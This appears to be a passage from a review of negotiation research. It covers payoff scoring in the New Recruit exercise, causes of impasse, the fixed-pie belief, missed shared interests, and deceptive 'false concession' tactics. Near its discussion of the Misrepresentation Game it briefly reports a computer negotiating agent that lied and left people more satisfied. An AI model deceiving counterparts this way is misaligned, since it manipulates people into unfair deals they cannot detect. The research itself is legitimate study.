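All 16 issues together would make about 33 trillion packages. Participants negotiated at most seven issues at a time, which make 823,543 packages, few enough for a computer to list easily. When payoffs add up across issues, the largest joint payoff can be found without listing the packages. Counting the packages in the bargaining zone requires looking at whole packages, because a gain on one issue can make up for a loss on another.

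### Scoring the deals

Here are five deals that a New Recruit pair might reach. The gains in the table are joint points above the middle options.

| Deal | Candidate | Recruiter | Joint | Share of 13,200 | Gain from trades | Gain from compatible issues | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split everything | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 36% | 0 | 0 | No |
| Match, but don't trade | 4,200 | 4,200 | 8,400 | 64% | 0 | 3,600 | No |
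| Candidate wins everything | 13,200 | −4,800 | 8,400 | 64% | 0 | 3,600 | Yes |
| Trade, but don't match | 4,800 | 4,800 | 9,600 | 73% | 4,800 | 0 | No |
| Trade and match | 6,600 | 6,600 | 13,200 | 100% | 4,800 | 3,600 | Yes |

The *deal closure rate* would count all five as equal successes, including the one in which the recruiter loses 4,800 points. A higher rate is better only if a good deal exists. Zhu and colleagues include a scenario called Site Purchase, in which the bargaining zone is empty, to screen out language models that don't reliably walk away. They also check that both sides' final records of the deal match, because two negotiators can each believe they have a deal but have different terms in mind.

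Averaging only the completed deals biases the results. Suppose one group of pairs always reaches a deal, with an average joint payoff of 9,000, and another reaches a deal 60 percent of the time, with an average of 11,000 when it does. The second group looks better if only completed deals count. If no deal is worth nothing, its true average is only 6,600. But if each side has a fallback worth 3,000, a pair that fails still gets 6,000, and the two groups tie at 9,000. Failures therefore can't be included correctly until the no-deal payoffs are specified, and most published tasks don't specify them. Warsitzka and colleagues pooled data on joint gains from 38,063 negotiations but on impasse rates from only 21,271, which suggests that many studies don't report how often talks failed.

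*Joint payoff* is the most common measure of how well a pair did together. It can't distinguish the one-sided deal from the one in which the parties matched but didn't trade, since both are worth 8,400. Economists also object to comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, side payments help because they show the rate at which people can turn a loss for one into a gain for the other.

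Salary in New Recruit works somewhat like a side payment. Each $2,000 of salary moves 1,500 points from one side to the other, so a party that gains from a trade can compensate the other point for point. If an experimenter pays both players the same amount per point, the joint payoff also measures the money the pair earned. This is enough to justify adding the two sides' points together in an exercise, though not in a real job offer.

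The *share of the maximum* depends on where the designer puts zero, so it can make tables of different sizes look more comparable than they are. If the designer adds 6,000 points to every salary option and to the no-deal payoff on both sides, the players face exactly the same choices. But splitting every issue down the middle now earns 16,800 of a possible 25,200 points, or 67 percent instead of 36. Measuring how far the players get from that compromise to the best joint deal avoids this problem. The MIT slides report an average joint payoff of 10,330 for one class, which is 78 percent of the 13,200 maximum but only 66 percent of the way from the compromise to the maximum.

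The maximum also has to come from the payoff table the players used. The points printed on those slides for Overseas Transfer allow a joint payoff of 14,800, but the slides' graph puts the frontier at 13,200. No pair in the class seems to have scored much above 13,000, so the students may have played the standard version. If they played the printed version, their average was 70 percent of the 14,800 maximum.

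*Surplus over no-deal payoffs*, which Zhu and colleagues use, also removes the arbitrary zero, and it measures what the parties gained by negotiating. However, it is very sensitive to the fallbacks. Splitting every issue in New Recruit yields 36 percent of the largest possible surplus when the fallbacks are zero, but only 9 percent when they are 2,000 each. Each party's share of the surplus becomes unstable when the total is this small. With fallbacks of 2,000, the even split gives each side a surplus of 400, and moving the starting date one step in the candidate's favor changes that to 1,000 for the candidate and −200 for the recruiter.

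*Distance from the Pareto frontier* measures how far a deal is from the nearest one that can't be improved for both sides. The one-sided deal scores zero, the best possible score, because any change would hurt the candidate. If the job in the deal worth 6,600 to each side moves from San Francisco to Atlanta, each side gets 6,300. The new deal is inefficient because both sides would prefer San Francisco, so it scores worse than the one-sided deal, though few people would consider it worse negotiating. The distance also changes if the designer rescales one side's points, even though the set of efficient deals stays the same.

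Researchers have to measure the distance for whole packages, because a package can be inefficient even when every issue, taken alone, is at an efficient option. This happens, for example, when a pair splits both the bonus and the vacation. *From Overload to Convergence* averages the distance across issues, which can therefore mislead.

*Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations* (Clyman, 1995) showed that every possible measure of joint performance includes a judgment about distribution in at least some negotiations. Joint payoff, for instance, scores the one-sided deal 4,800 points below the best one, though both are efficient. Reporting the two individual payoffs next to any joint score is an easy precaution.

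Scoring trades and compatible issues separately comes closest to explaining what went wrong. A pair that makes every possible trade but misses both shared interests gets a joint payoff of 9,600, and so does a pair that agrees on both shared interests but makes only a quarter of the possible gains from trade. The first pair needs to learn to ask what the other side wants, and the second needs to learn to exchange concessions. *Negotiator's Dilemma* gets a rough compatible score by asking for a show of hands on how many pairs agreed on a division other than A or a city other than San Francisco.

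A good score on compatible issues doesn't prove that the parties understood each other. A pair choosing at random would pick San Francisco one time in five, and a recruiter who has guessed that the candidate wants it can pretend that agreeing is a concession. To find out what the players believed, researchers have to ask them or read the transcript. Trade scores have a similar weakness, because a candidate who simply wins on the bonus and loses on vacation may reach the best joint options without noticing the exchange.

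Points also leave out anything the designer didn't put in the table. INSEAD's candidates have to get as many points as they can while keeping a good relationship with the recruiter, but only the points count toward their total. Someone who gives up 500 points to protect the relationship gets a lower score despite following the instructions. Each side therefore also rates, from 1 to 7 on the school's form, how the negotiation affected the relationship. In Urmi's experiment, people who became more insistent on their own positions after the outside option changed reported less rapport, even after adjusting for the points they and their partners earned. The change in their behavior didn't reliably predict the points.

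## How the mix of issues affects whether a deal is reached

The choice of issues limits how often people can sensibly agree, however well they bargain, because some pairs of payoff tables have thousands of packages in the bargaining zone and some have none.

### Where the bargaining zone comes from

Suppose New Recruit covered only its two distributive issues, salary and starting date. Sheremeta's teaching slides on the exercise, *Multi-Issue Negotiations*, give both sides a no-deal payoff of zero. The two sides' salary points add up to −6,000 and their starting-date points to 2,400, so their combined total is −3,600 whatever they choose. An even split costs each side 1,800 points. If the candidate wins both issues, the candidate gains 2,400 points and the recruiter loses 6,000. None of the 25 possible contracts leaves both sides better off than no deal, so they should walk away.

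Choosing Division A and San Francisco, the options both sides prefer on the two compatible issues, adds 2,400 points but still leaves the pair 1,200 below zero. The four integrative issues add 9,600 points at their middle options and 14,400 with full trades. With all eight issues in the contract, the pair gets 4,800 points by choosing the middle option on every issue and 13,200 by making every trade and choosing Division A and San Francisco.

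Which issues seem to create the bargaining zone depends partly on where the designer sets zero on each issue's point scale. If both sides got 3,000 more points for every salary option and 3,000 fewer for every bonus option, each complete package would be worth the same as before, but salary and starting date alone would be worth 2,400 points to the two sides combined instead of −3,600. When the contract has to cover all eight issues, whether a deal is worthwhile depends only on how whole packages compare with no deal.

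If each side has a fallback worth 3,000 points, both should refuse a deal that splits every issue, because it gives each of them only 2,400. Changing the salary wouldn't help, since the deal gives the pair 4,800 points in total and they need more than 6,000. Trading and matching gives each side 6,600, which both should accept. Either one alone is also enough, since matching gives each side 4,200 and trading gives each 4,800. If the fallbacks rose to 5,000, neither alone would be enough.

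Salary can determine whether a deal is reached, though, when one side needs more points than the other. Suppose the candidate's fallback is worth 8,000 points and the recruiter's 4,000. The candidate should turn down the deal worth 6,600 to each. Raising the salary one step, to $88,000, changes the payoffs to 8,100 for the candidate and 5,100 for the recruiter, so both should accept. Without salary or another way to compensate one side, a pair could find every trade and still have no deal that suits both.

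As in Urmi's hiring task, fewer packages are acceptable to both sides when their alternatives to a deal are better. Roughly half of New Recruit's 390,625 packages give both sides more than zero points, but fewer than a tenth give both more than 3,000. A pair with worthless alternatives can therefore reach a deal even if they bargain badly, but they have to bargain better as their alternatives improve.

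### What pulls the other way

Adding issues can create a bargaining zone, but it also makes packages within that zone harder to find. Sheremeta's students get 30 minutes to reach a deal. A pair that considered a new package every minute would get through 30 of the 390,625 possible packages. Most people don't search at random, but they tend to start with packages that favor themselves, which are often outside the zone.

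Deals can also fail because the rules require agreement on every issue. In the INSEAD version of the job negotiation, a pair that settles seven issues but not the eighth has no contract. If a pair had an independent 95 percent chance of settling each of eight issues, it would settle all eight only 66 percent of the time. Real bargainers can do better, because someone stuck on one issue can offer a concession on another.

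This remedy fails when a party regards an issue as sacred. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of research on talks that end without agreement, describes a study of Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees. Offers of economic compensation backfired because people felt insulted by the suggestion that they would sell their values. Symbolic concessions worked better.

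The third problem is that a larger surplus gives the parties more to argue about. Suppose both fallbacks are worth 3,000 points, and the pair has found every trade and both shared interests. The candidate thinks 8,000 points is a fair share for herself, and the recruiter thinks 6,000 is fair for himself. Together they want 14,000 points, but only 13,200 are available. If neither gives way, each gets 3,000 points instead of a deal that could have given them both more than twice that.

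People's ideas of fairness tend to favor themselves. In one study in the review, teachers' unions compared their salary demands with the highest-paying districts, while school boards compared their offers with lower-paying ones. The reviewers report that such biases grow with the complexity of the negotiation. But parties also lose more by holding out when the surplus is larger, and theory alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

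There is surprisingly little evidence that conceding on distributive issues helps avoid deadlock. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, say that earlier studies had small samples and produced mixed results. Designers of bargaining tasks still have good reason to include such issues. The rental task in *From Overload to Convergence* includes a purely distributive issue, the guest policy, partly to add conflict and partly because real leases contain such terms.

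### How and why talks fail

Negotiations outside the laboratory often fail. When Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their most recent negotiation, 29 percent said it had ended without agreement. They also cite an analysis of 25 million negotiations on eBay, 55 percent of which failed. The eBay figure is weak evidence about negotiations with mixed issues, since buyers and sellers there mostly haggle over price.

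The review sorts impasses by who saw a benefit in stopping. An impasse is "wanted" if both sides did, "forced" if only one did, and "unwanted" if neither did. When the reviewers asked people about their latest failed negotiation, 17 percent described a wanted impasse, 39 percent a forced one and 44 percent an unwanted one. These figures are only rough estimates because they rely on one party's memory of what both parties wanted.

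The causes also fall into three groups. Structural causes exist before the talks begin and include strong alternatives, a narrow bargaining zone, time pressure and poor means of communication. In one experiment, 50 percent of negotiations by email failed, compared with 30 percent of those face to face. In another, a friendly phone call beforehand cut the failure rate of online negotiations from 60 to 40 percent. Hiring an agent can also prevent a deal, because the agent's fee comes out of the surplus.

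How negotiators treat each other also affects whether they reach a deal. Extreme first offers can offend people, and in one experiment negotiators gave up money to punish angry counterparts who seemed selfish. When experimenters told buyers to mimic the seller's body language, 67 percent of pairs reached a deal, compared with 12.5 percent of pairs without that instruction. The effect probably wouldn't be that large in every setting, but it shows that the payoff tables alone don't determine the share of pairs that reach a deal.

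The last group is errors in how people understand the situation. Negotiators who know too little about the other side's goals miss acceptable deals, and irrelevant information can take the place of the discussion they need to find trades. People also reach more impasses when they see the outcomes as losses. In New Recruit, every salary option is worth zero or less to both sides, so people might find the salary easier to settle if the designer scored the same options as gains.

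The causes of impasses are harder to match to types than the three-way scheme suggests. The reviewers first classify impasses caused by mental errors as unwanted, but later say that self-serving ideas of fairness lead to wanted ones. Both descriptions make sense, because two people may each want to walk away after misjudging what is fair, then regret it once they see the payoff tables.

### More issues, more failures?

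Adding issues can create acceptable deals but also make them harder to find, so the net effect has to be measured. Warsitzka and colleagues examined impasse rates from 21,271 negotiations and found no effect of the number of issues. They did find that joint gains fell once an exercise had more than three issues.

However, the comparison is between different exercises. A three-issue exercise and an eight-issue one usually also differ in their stories, fallbacks, instructions and bargaining-zone widths, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the number of issues. Two opposite effects could also cancel out.

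The researchers used this method because there were so few direct experiments. In *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces*, Warsitzka (2020) counted only six in which people negotiated with each other over different numbers of issues, three of them from his own project. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, in the same thesis, covered 22,914 negotiations but couldn't have found an effect on whether a deal was reached, because it was about the quality of agreements and so excluded impasses.

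Arnold and O'Connor, in *When less is more*, ran a better-controlled test by randomly assigning 312 students to negotiate over either three or seven issues connected with a class trip. In both versions, a negotiator who won every issue earned 1,300 points. Splitting every issue gave each side 650, and making all the trades while splitting the distributive issues gave each side 1,000. Because assignment was random and the point totals were equal, the number of issues caused the differences between the two groups.

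Before bargaining, students with three issues hoped for an average of 920 points, and they ended up with 789. Those with seven issues hoped for 806 and ended up with 737. The three-issue group got 40 percent of the way from the 650-point compromise to the 1,000-point deal, and the seven-issue group got 25 percent. Students with seven issues were also worse at guessing the other side's points. They used an average of 19 of their 30 minutes, so running out of time doesn't explain their worse results.

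Arnold and O'Connor's explanation is that extra issues lowered people's ambitions and made the other side harder to understand. The evidence for this is weaker, because they measured people's goals and understanding of the other side but did not vary either experimentally. Students guessed the other side's payoff table after the negotiation, so pairs that bargained well may have learned more about each other while bargaining.

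Lower goals might help people agree. Two students who each want 920 points need 1,840 of the 2,000 available, so both can be satisfied only if they find most of the trades. Two who each want 806 need only 1,612, so they can miss more trades and still both be satisfied. The experiment can't test this, because only eight pairs, or 5 percent, failed to agree. Arnold and O'Connor dropped those pairs from the analysis and didn't say how many had seven issues. With so few failures, even a six-to-two split could easily be due to chance.

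Warsitzka's experiments compared negotiations over five issues with negotiations over nine. In the basic version, both payoff tables gave a pair 94,000 points in total if they split everything and 126,000 at best. Both tables had 45 options, since the five issues had nine options each and the nine issues had five. But the number of possible packages rose from 59,049 with five issues to 1,953,125 with nine. People with nine issues made more trades, but worse ones, and reached lower joint payoffs.

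According to *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022), the published account of these experiments, people split a longer list of issues into more groups, which spread the integrative issues across different groups. When the researchers controlled how those issues were grouped, having nine issues was no longer a disadvantage. *Structuring success* tests whether deliberately grouping issues helps negotiators with long agendas.

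Another of the experiments is more informative about whether a deal is reached, because its nine-issue table was worth twice as much as its five-issue one. With nine issues, a pair could earn 188,000 points by splitting every issue and 252,000 at best. People with nine issues reached less efficient agreements but higher joint payoffs. The higher payoff matters more for reaching a deal. If the no-deal payoffs stay the same, a pair that simply splits all nine issues has 62,000 more points to share than the most a pair with five issues can earn.

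This advantage depends on what happens to an issue the parties leave out. If a company and a candidate don't discuss moving expenses, the candidate may get nothing for them, so adding the issue creates value. But if company policy would cover them anyway, the candidate already has much of that value, and adding the issue mostly gives the two sides one more thing to settle.

In interviews for *"The more, the merrier" or "less is more"?* (2020), 46 business negotiators said that more issues made talks more complex but gave them more ways to make concessions. Sellers saw benefits in adding issues, while buyers were ambivalent. Schweinsberg and colleagues recommend adding issues when the bargaining zone is narrow. The New Recruit figures show why this can work, but only if including the new issues is worth more to the pair than leaving them out.

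### Exercises that make agreement easy

Another reason the meta-analysis may have found no effect on impasses is that the exercises produce so few. Hüffmeier and colleagues, whom the review cites, found that nearly 64 percent of the effects in their meta-analysis came from studies that rewarded people only if they agreed. A candidate who will be paid nothing without a deal has a reason to accept almost any contract, even if the instructions describe good alternatives.

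Many exercises also have much wider bargaining zones than real negotiations. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite New Recruit and a company sale called Biopharm-Seltek as examples. They estimate the zone in the company sale at 72 to 100 percent, compared with about 5 percent in car purchases. These percentages describe price ranges and don't apply directly to packages with several issues. Still, because negotiators in New Recruit score zero without a deal, they can bargain poorly and still reach an agreement that is better than none.

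Instructions may matter just as much. In a 2013 study described by the reviewers, 29 percent of negotiations between two Americans or two Taiwanese failed. Taiwanese pairs accounted for 15 of the 17 failures. For a second study, the researchers told participants that their goal was to negotiate an agreement worth as many points as possible, and that they needed at least 100 points to agree. Only one of 87 negotiations failed. The change in wording probably explains most of the drop, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the two sets of instructions, so differences between the samples may have contributed.

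The reviewers also searched more than 175 teaching exercises and found 3,055 words about agreement and 232 about impasse. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a search for "agree" also finds "disagree". Even so, the number of references to a deal strongly suggests that the professor would prefer one.

### When no deal is the right result

An impasse is harmful if the parties could have reached a package that both preferred to no deal. If no such package exists, walking away is correct. In New Recruit, the two sides can get at most 13,200 points together, so if each had a fallback worth 7,000 points, any deal would leave at least one of them worse off than no deal. The best negotiators would discover this quickly and stop.

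Refusing an offer can be right even when a bargaining zone exists. If both sides have fallbacks of 3,000, a candidate should refuse a final offer of the middle option on every issue, because that deal would leave both sides worse off than no deal. Accepting it would raise the closure rate, but the pair's mistake was failing to find one of the better packages.

People sometimes accept deals that are worse for them than their alternative, which Schweinsberg and colleagues call "agreement bias". The explanations they cite are that some people value agreement for its own sake and that some fail to work out that their alternative is better. Good rapport can also lead people to accept agreements against their own interests.

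The reviewers also argue that one or both parties may reasonably prefer an impasse even when the bargaining zone is positive. A company might refuse a profitable deal to show other suppliers that it is tough. A union leader might wait because the members aren't ready to accept terms they would accept next month. But if the no-deal payoff includes the value of a tough reputation or a later deal, the bargaining zone may turn out to be empty.

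In a scored exercise, the designer has fixed those values, so one can list the packages to see whether a pair missed a good deal or was right to stop. Schweinsberg and colleagues recommend reporting the number of impasses in each condition and the average payoff, both for agreements alone and for all negotiations, with failed talks scored at the no-deal payoff. Of the 1,015 studies they examined, 19 scored failed talks this way, and 585 didn't mention impasses in their results.

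## Why people miss or misstate interests they share

Most pairs in scored exercises reach a deal, but on compatible issues they sometimes settle on an option neither wanted. Some negotiators assume a conflict that isn't there. Others know that the two sides agree but hide it, hoping to get a concession in return for "giving in".

### The fixed-pie belief

The *fixed-pie belief* is the assumption that the other side's interests and priorities are exactly opposed to one's own. Bazerman quotes an example from Congressman Floyd Spence, who was discussing a proposed nuclear agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept a treaty only if it was in their interest, and in that case "it can't be in our best interest".

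Thompson and Hastie measured how common the belief is and whether it survives a negotiation. Drake's (1995) dissertation on international negotiation, *To Err Is Human*, describes their task as the sale of a car, with 180 participants. Buyers and sellers had to agree on the financing, delivery date, color and tax rate, with five options for each. Financing and delivery were worth more to one side, and color and tax rate to the other, so a pair could gain by trading. The researchers asked the negotiators at the start, after five minutes and at the end to estimate what the other side would earn from each option.

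Someone with a fixed-pie belief fills in the other side's payoff table by reversing their own. If a seller's earnings rise from zero to $4,000 across the financing options, the seller guesses that the buyer's earnings fall from $4,000 to zero in the same steps.

People with a fixed-pie belief miss good trades. In New Recruit, trading vacation for bonus gives each side 1,200 more points than settling on the middle option for both issues. A candidate with this belief would expect the recruiter to lose 1,200 points from the trade, and so wouldn't propose it.

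Thompson and Hastie report that most negotiators began with this belief. According to Drake's account of the car sale, nearly all did, and those who held it made more demands, used more pressure and earned less. Many people learned during the talks that joint gains were possible, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who understood the other side's interests early earned more than those who understood them later.

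Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found the same assumption in rating scales and in what negotiators said when thinking aloud. This suggests that people who had no idea what the other side wanted weren't simply copying their own table because the researchers had asked for numbers. Beliefs after five minutes of talks predicted how well people did, but beliefs held beforehand didn't. Nearly everyone started with the same mistake, so it couldn't explain much of the difference between good and bad results. The link with later beliefs may partly reflect the other person, since a talkative counterpart makes it easier both to understand their interests and to reach a good deal.

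Because the participants in the studies Drake reviewed were all American or Western, Drake tested whether negotiators with a more collectivist outlook would be less prone to the error. Cultural orientation affected people's judgments, but no more strongly than other features of the negotiation.

### Mistaking agreement for conflict

The *incompatibility error* is the belief that interests conflict on an issue where they coincide. In New Recruit, a candidate makes this error by assuming the recruiter wants Division E when both want Division A.

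Thompson and Hastie found the two errors to be unrelated, which is odd because a negotiator who fully believed in a fixed pie would make both. This is probably because people correct them by learning different things. Finding a trade requires knowing how much each issue matters to the other side, while recognizing a compatible issue requires knowing only which option the other side likes best. A candidate can learn that the recruiter cares a great deal about vacation and still assume that the recruiter wants Division E.

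The lack of a correlation is fairly weak evidence, though, because errors that almost everyone makes can't correlate strongly with anything. *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance* (Thompson, 1990) provides better evidence. With practice, negotiators got better at logrolling, but their ability to recognize similar interests remained "markedly limited". If a single misunderstanding caused both errors, practice should have reduced both.

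Practice may help so little partly because bargainers get no sign of the mistake. A candidate who asks for Division A and gets it cannot tell from the result whether the recruiter gave in or wanted the same thing. Bazerman reports that negotiators who agreed on the option both preferred often believed they had "beat" the other side, which left them too confident in their ability to persuade.

Negotiating in teams seems to help with both problems. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found in *Team negotiation* that teams discovered compatible interests more often than people negotiating alone, and also made more beneficial trades. When at least one side was a team, negotiators exchanged more information and judged the other party more accurately. Friendship didn't add to the advantage, and teams of friends made less accurate judgments than teams of non-friends.

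### How often pairs miss the shared option

In the eight-issue simulation that Bazerman credits to Thompson, 39 percent of pairs failed to agree on the option both sides preferred for at least one of the two compatible issues. Bazerman doesn't name the original study or give its sample size, so the figure is hard to assess. It also counts pairs rather than issues, which can make the error look more frequent. The failure rate per issue was between 19.5 percent, if each of those pairs missed only one issue, and 39 percent, if they all missed both.

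*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports that about one in five agreements was lose-lose in the 32 experiments that Thompson and Hrebec pooled. In a lose-lose agreement, both parties would have preferred another option on a compatible issue. This rate is close to the lower of the two per-issue rates in Thompson's simulation, although the experiments may have counted failures differently.

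People do much better than chance. With five options per issue, a pair choosing at random would miss the shared favorite on at least one of two compatible issues 96 percent of the time. But a one-in-five failure rate is still high for issues on which both sides prefer the same option.

The rate of lose-lose agreements doesn't show how much the parties lost. In New Recruit, each side loses 600 points if they settle on Division B instead of Division A, and 2,400 if they settle on Division E, but either outcome counts as one lose-lose agreement.

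A considerate pair could end up with such a deal. The candidate wants Division A, assumes that the recruiter wants Division E, and proposes Division C as a compromise. The recruiter also wants Division A but assumes that the candidate wants Division E, so is relieved and accepts. Both would have done better if the candidate had insisted on Division A.

Thompson and Hrebec note that people sometimes settle for the worse option even when they realize that their interests are compatible. Distrust could be one reason. In a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, which Bazerman describes, two groups judged the same arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 percent thought it strongly favored the Soviet Union. When people believed it came from Ronald Reagan, only 27 percent thought it favored the Soviet Union. A negotiator who reacted this way might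 become suspicious of Division A because the other side proposed it.

### What observers notice

Neutral observers can be better at spotting shared interests than the people negotiating. In the first of three experiments in *They saw a negotiation* (Thompson, 1995), partisan and neutral observers watched a negotiation. The neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests.

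That could be simply because observers don't have to bargain while they listen. The other two experiments suggest that taking sides also matters, because they compared partisan and neutral observers, none of whom had to bargain. Greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate and partisans less accurate, and so did making people accountable for their judgments. Advice to concentrate harder may therefore backfire on someone who already has a side. The partisans who weren't accountable were the most confident group.

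The partisans recalled the video as well as the other observers did, so they hadn't just forgotten more of it. They seem to have interpreted the same conversation differently. The conversation must also have contained enough clues for an outsider to work out what the two sides had in common.

Negotiators could learn more about what the other side wants by asking, but they rarely do. In research that Drake reviews, they spent less than 10 percent of their bargaining time exchanging information about preferences and priorities. Telling them that the other side's priorities might differ from their own didn't make them exchange more. Yet when just one negotiator gave or asked for such information, the pair's results improved significantly.

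The fixed-pie belief may discourage questions. Negotiators who think the other side wants the exact opposite have no reason to ask what it wants, and see no point in volunteering their own preferences, which they assume it already knows. Drake found this explanation appealing but noted in 1995 that nobody had tested it.

Keeping quiet can also be sensible. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She hides the deadline so that the seller won't hold out for more money. The seller would also like to close quickly but doesn't want to look eager. As a result, they may never find out that they want the same closing date.

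### Selling a false concession

A negotiator who discovers a shared interest first can exploit it. In New Recruit, for example, a recruiter who realizes that the candidate also wants Division A can claim to prefer Division E, then pretend to concede Division A in exchange for a 1 August start date.

Compared with the middle options on both issues, the candidate gains 1,200 points on the division and loses 1,200 on the starting date. The recruiter appears to have made a similar sacrifice but gains 1,200 points on each issue. If both had been open about wanting Division A and had split the difference on the date, each would have gained 1,200 points.

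| Outcome | Candidate's gain over the middle options | Recruiter's gain over the middle options |
|---|---|---|
| Both admit they want Division A and keep the middle date | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The recruiter "concedes" Division A in return for 1 August | 0 | 2,400 |

The lie does not reduce the joint payoff. If the pair also makes every possible trade and keeps the middle salary, the deal is still worth the maximum of 13,200 points. It is Pareto-efficient and has both compatible issues at their best option, so it would rate as excellent bargaining on the usual scores. But the recruiter gets 7,800 points and the candidate 5,400, when an honest pair could have had 6,600 each.

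In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied a laboratory negotiation where both parties wanted the same outcome on one issue. In 28 percent of negotiations, participants pretended to want a different outcome so that agreeing would look like a concession. They were more likely to do this if they had individualistic motives, and less likely if both parties had realized that they agreed, presumably because people won't give anything in return for a concession they know is false.

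Some negotiators misrepresented their interests by lying about what they wanted, and others by keeping quiet when the other person made a favorable offer. If a candidate says, "I'll start on 1 August if you give me Division A," a recruiter who also wants Division A can agree without saying anything untrue. The recruiter gains mostly because of the candidate's incompatibility error, the mistaken belief that they want different divisions.

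O'Connor and Carnevale recorded only whether deception occurred in a negotiation, as Schweitzer (2005) points out in *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*. A single evasive remark could therefore count the same as repeated lying, so the 28 percent figure is a poor measure of how much deception there was.

The people who used the tactic got favorable outcomes, but the best predictor of those outcomes was how much they had aimed to get, ahead of how accurately they understood the other side. Ambitious negotiators might have done well without lying, so it is harder to say how much of the gain came from the lie. A cleaner test would have an accomplice make the same offers to everyone and vary only what the accomplice claimed to want.

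*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) analyzes a related lie. In its example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5. The woman values each apple at $10 and the oranges at nothing. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him one apple and all the oranges, which gives each of them $20. If she instead claims to like all the fruit equally, she can take the three apples and give him the three oranges. He gets $15 and thinks she has $15 too, but her share is worth $30 to her.

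Gratch and colleagues call the apples a "common-value issue", but the two people are competing for them, so they aren't a compatible issue in the usual sense. The woman is pretending to care about the oranges so that she can get something in return for giving them up. Like the recruiter's lie, hers is plausible because people with a fixed-pie belief already expect the other side to want whatever they want. Gratch and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with a deal from a lying computer agent than with the same deal from an honest one, so a counterpart's satisfaction is poor evidence that a deal was fair.

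The tactic is risky on a compatible issue. If the recruiter insists on Division E, the candidate may offer to accept it in return for an early starting date. The recruiter must then either back down or take an assignment that gives each of them 2,400 fewer points than Division A. The lie can therefore produce a lose-lose agreement even though the recruiter knew what both sides wanted.

The possibility of such lies also gives honest negotiators a reason to be guarded. If a candidate announces at the start that Division A is essential, the recruiter can demand concessions on other issues in return for agreeing to it. But if both sides keep quiet for this reason, they are more likely to miss the interest they share.

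### Would real parties find out by talking?

One objection is that experimenters create the problem. They include an issue on which both sides want the same outcome, hide each player's payoffs from the other, and then count how many pairs fail to notice that they agree. Real people have reasons for what they want, and those reasons tend to come up. A candidate who wants to work in Denver will probably mention having family there. If the company also wants the candidate in Denver, someone will say so, and they won't need to negotiate the location.

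*Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability* states that conflicts arise whenever parties *perceive* their interests as incompatible. By that definition, two people who both want Denver can have a real conflict over it as long as neither knows what the other wants. The same passage nevertheless treats shared interests as unproblematic, stating that "no interpersonal conflict emerges" when parties have convergent interests.

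Talking doesn't seem to be enough for negotiators to discover the interests they share. In Thompson's 1995 study, negotiators talked but missed shared interests that neutral observers found in the same conversation. Talking helps only if people use it to find out what the other side wants, and they spend little of their time doing that.

The objection is stronger as a point about frequency. Real parties may settle many of the matters they agree on before anyone thinks of them as issues. If so, the experiments show how people handle a shared interest once it is on the agenda as a possible dispute, but not how often shared interests get there. The rate of one in five comes from agreements in experiments, so applying it to ordinary contracts would be a mistake.

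Newer evidence supports the general pattern but doesn't settle the rate. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the human error well replicated, and they found that language-model agents missed a compatible issue in 76.6 percent of their deals. Yang and Nyarko's experiment with people is more useful against the objection, because it had no payoff tables or fixed options. Pairs of strangers negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat and could add any terms they liked. Among pairs who would get no further help, only 8 of 83 agreements had anything in the field for non-price terms.

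In the other group, a language model interviewed each side privately after the deal and then proposed a post-settlement settlement of the kind Raiffa recommended. Every proposal added terms, most often about the timing of the sale, payment or the transfer of the domain. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of 75 proposals, so hardly anyone was paid to accept the new terms.

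These people could have talked about closing dates and transfer arrangements, but few of them wrote any into their agreements. However, some people may have accepted terms they didn't care about, so agreement on a term doesn't prove that both sides wanted it. The experiment also didn't remove the planting entirely, since each participant received background information written for the role. In a stricter test, researchers would privately ask both sides of a real negotiation beforehand what they wanted on every issue, then check how many of the shared preferences made it into the contract.

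## How people find trades between issues

Two negotiators who both want Denver only need to find out that they agree. Trading is harder because each has to accept a worse option on one issue and rely on the other negotiator to make up for it on another issue.

### Working out a trade

In the job offer, the best trade gives the candidate $100,000 and the company a 1 June start. To find this trade, at least one of them has to learn how much the date matters to the other, and they have to discuss the date before they settle the salary.

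Suppose the company and the candidate settle one issue at a time instead. They split the difference on salary at $95,000. When they get to the date, moving from 1 July to 1 June would gain the company 30 points and lose the candidate only 10, but the company can't offer more salary in return because they have already settled it. Even if they then realize that both want Denver, their joint payoff is 120 points instead of 140. They could have avoided this by treating every agreement as provisional until they had settled the whole package.

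In Warsitzka's experiments on long agendas, people made better trades when tradable issues were in the same group, which supports discussing those issues together. When negotiators group the issues themselves, though, the better negotiators may also be better at grouping. The order of topics may matter too. Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024), in *Integrative Negotiation*, cite research suggesting that people who have started haggling over price rarely go back to looking for joint gains, because they tend to respond to haggling with more haggling.

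Chang and his coauthors also cite Pruitt's list of the ways people find joint gains. Negotiators can tell each other their priorities, infer them from each other's offers, or use trial and error. Trial and error works even if nobody states a priority. The candidate decides on a total, say 60 points, and tries out the four packages that reach it.

| Package | Candidate | Company |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, 1 June, Denver | 60 | 80 |
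| $100,000, 1 July, Chicago | 60 | 40 |
| $95,000, 1 August, Denver | 60 | 40 |
| $100,000, 1 August, Boston | 60 | 0 |

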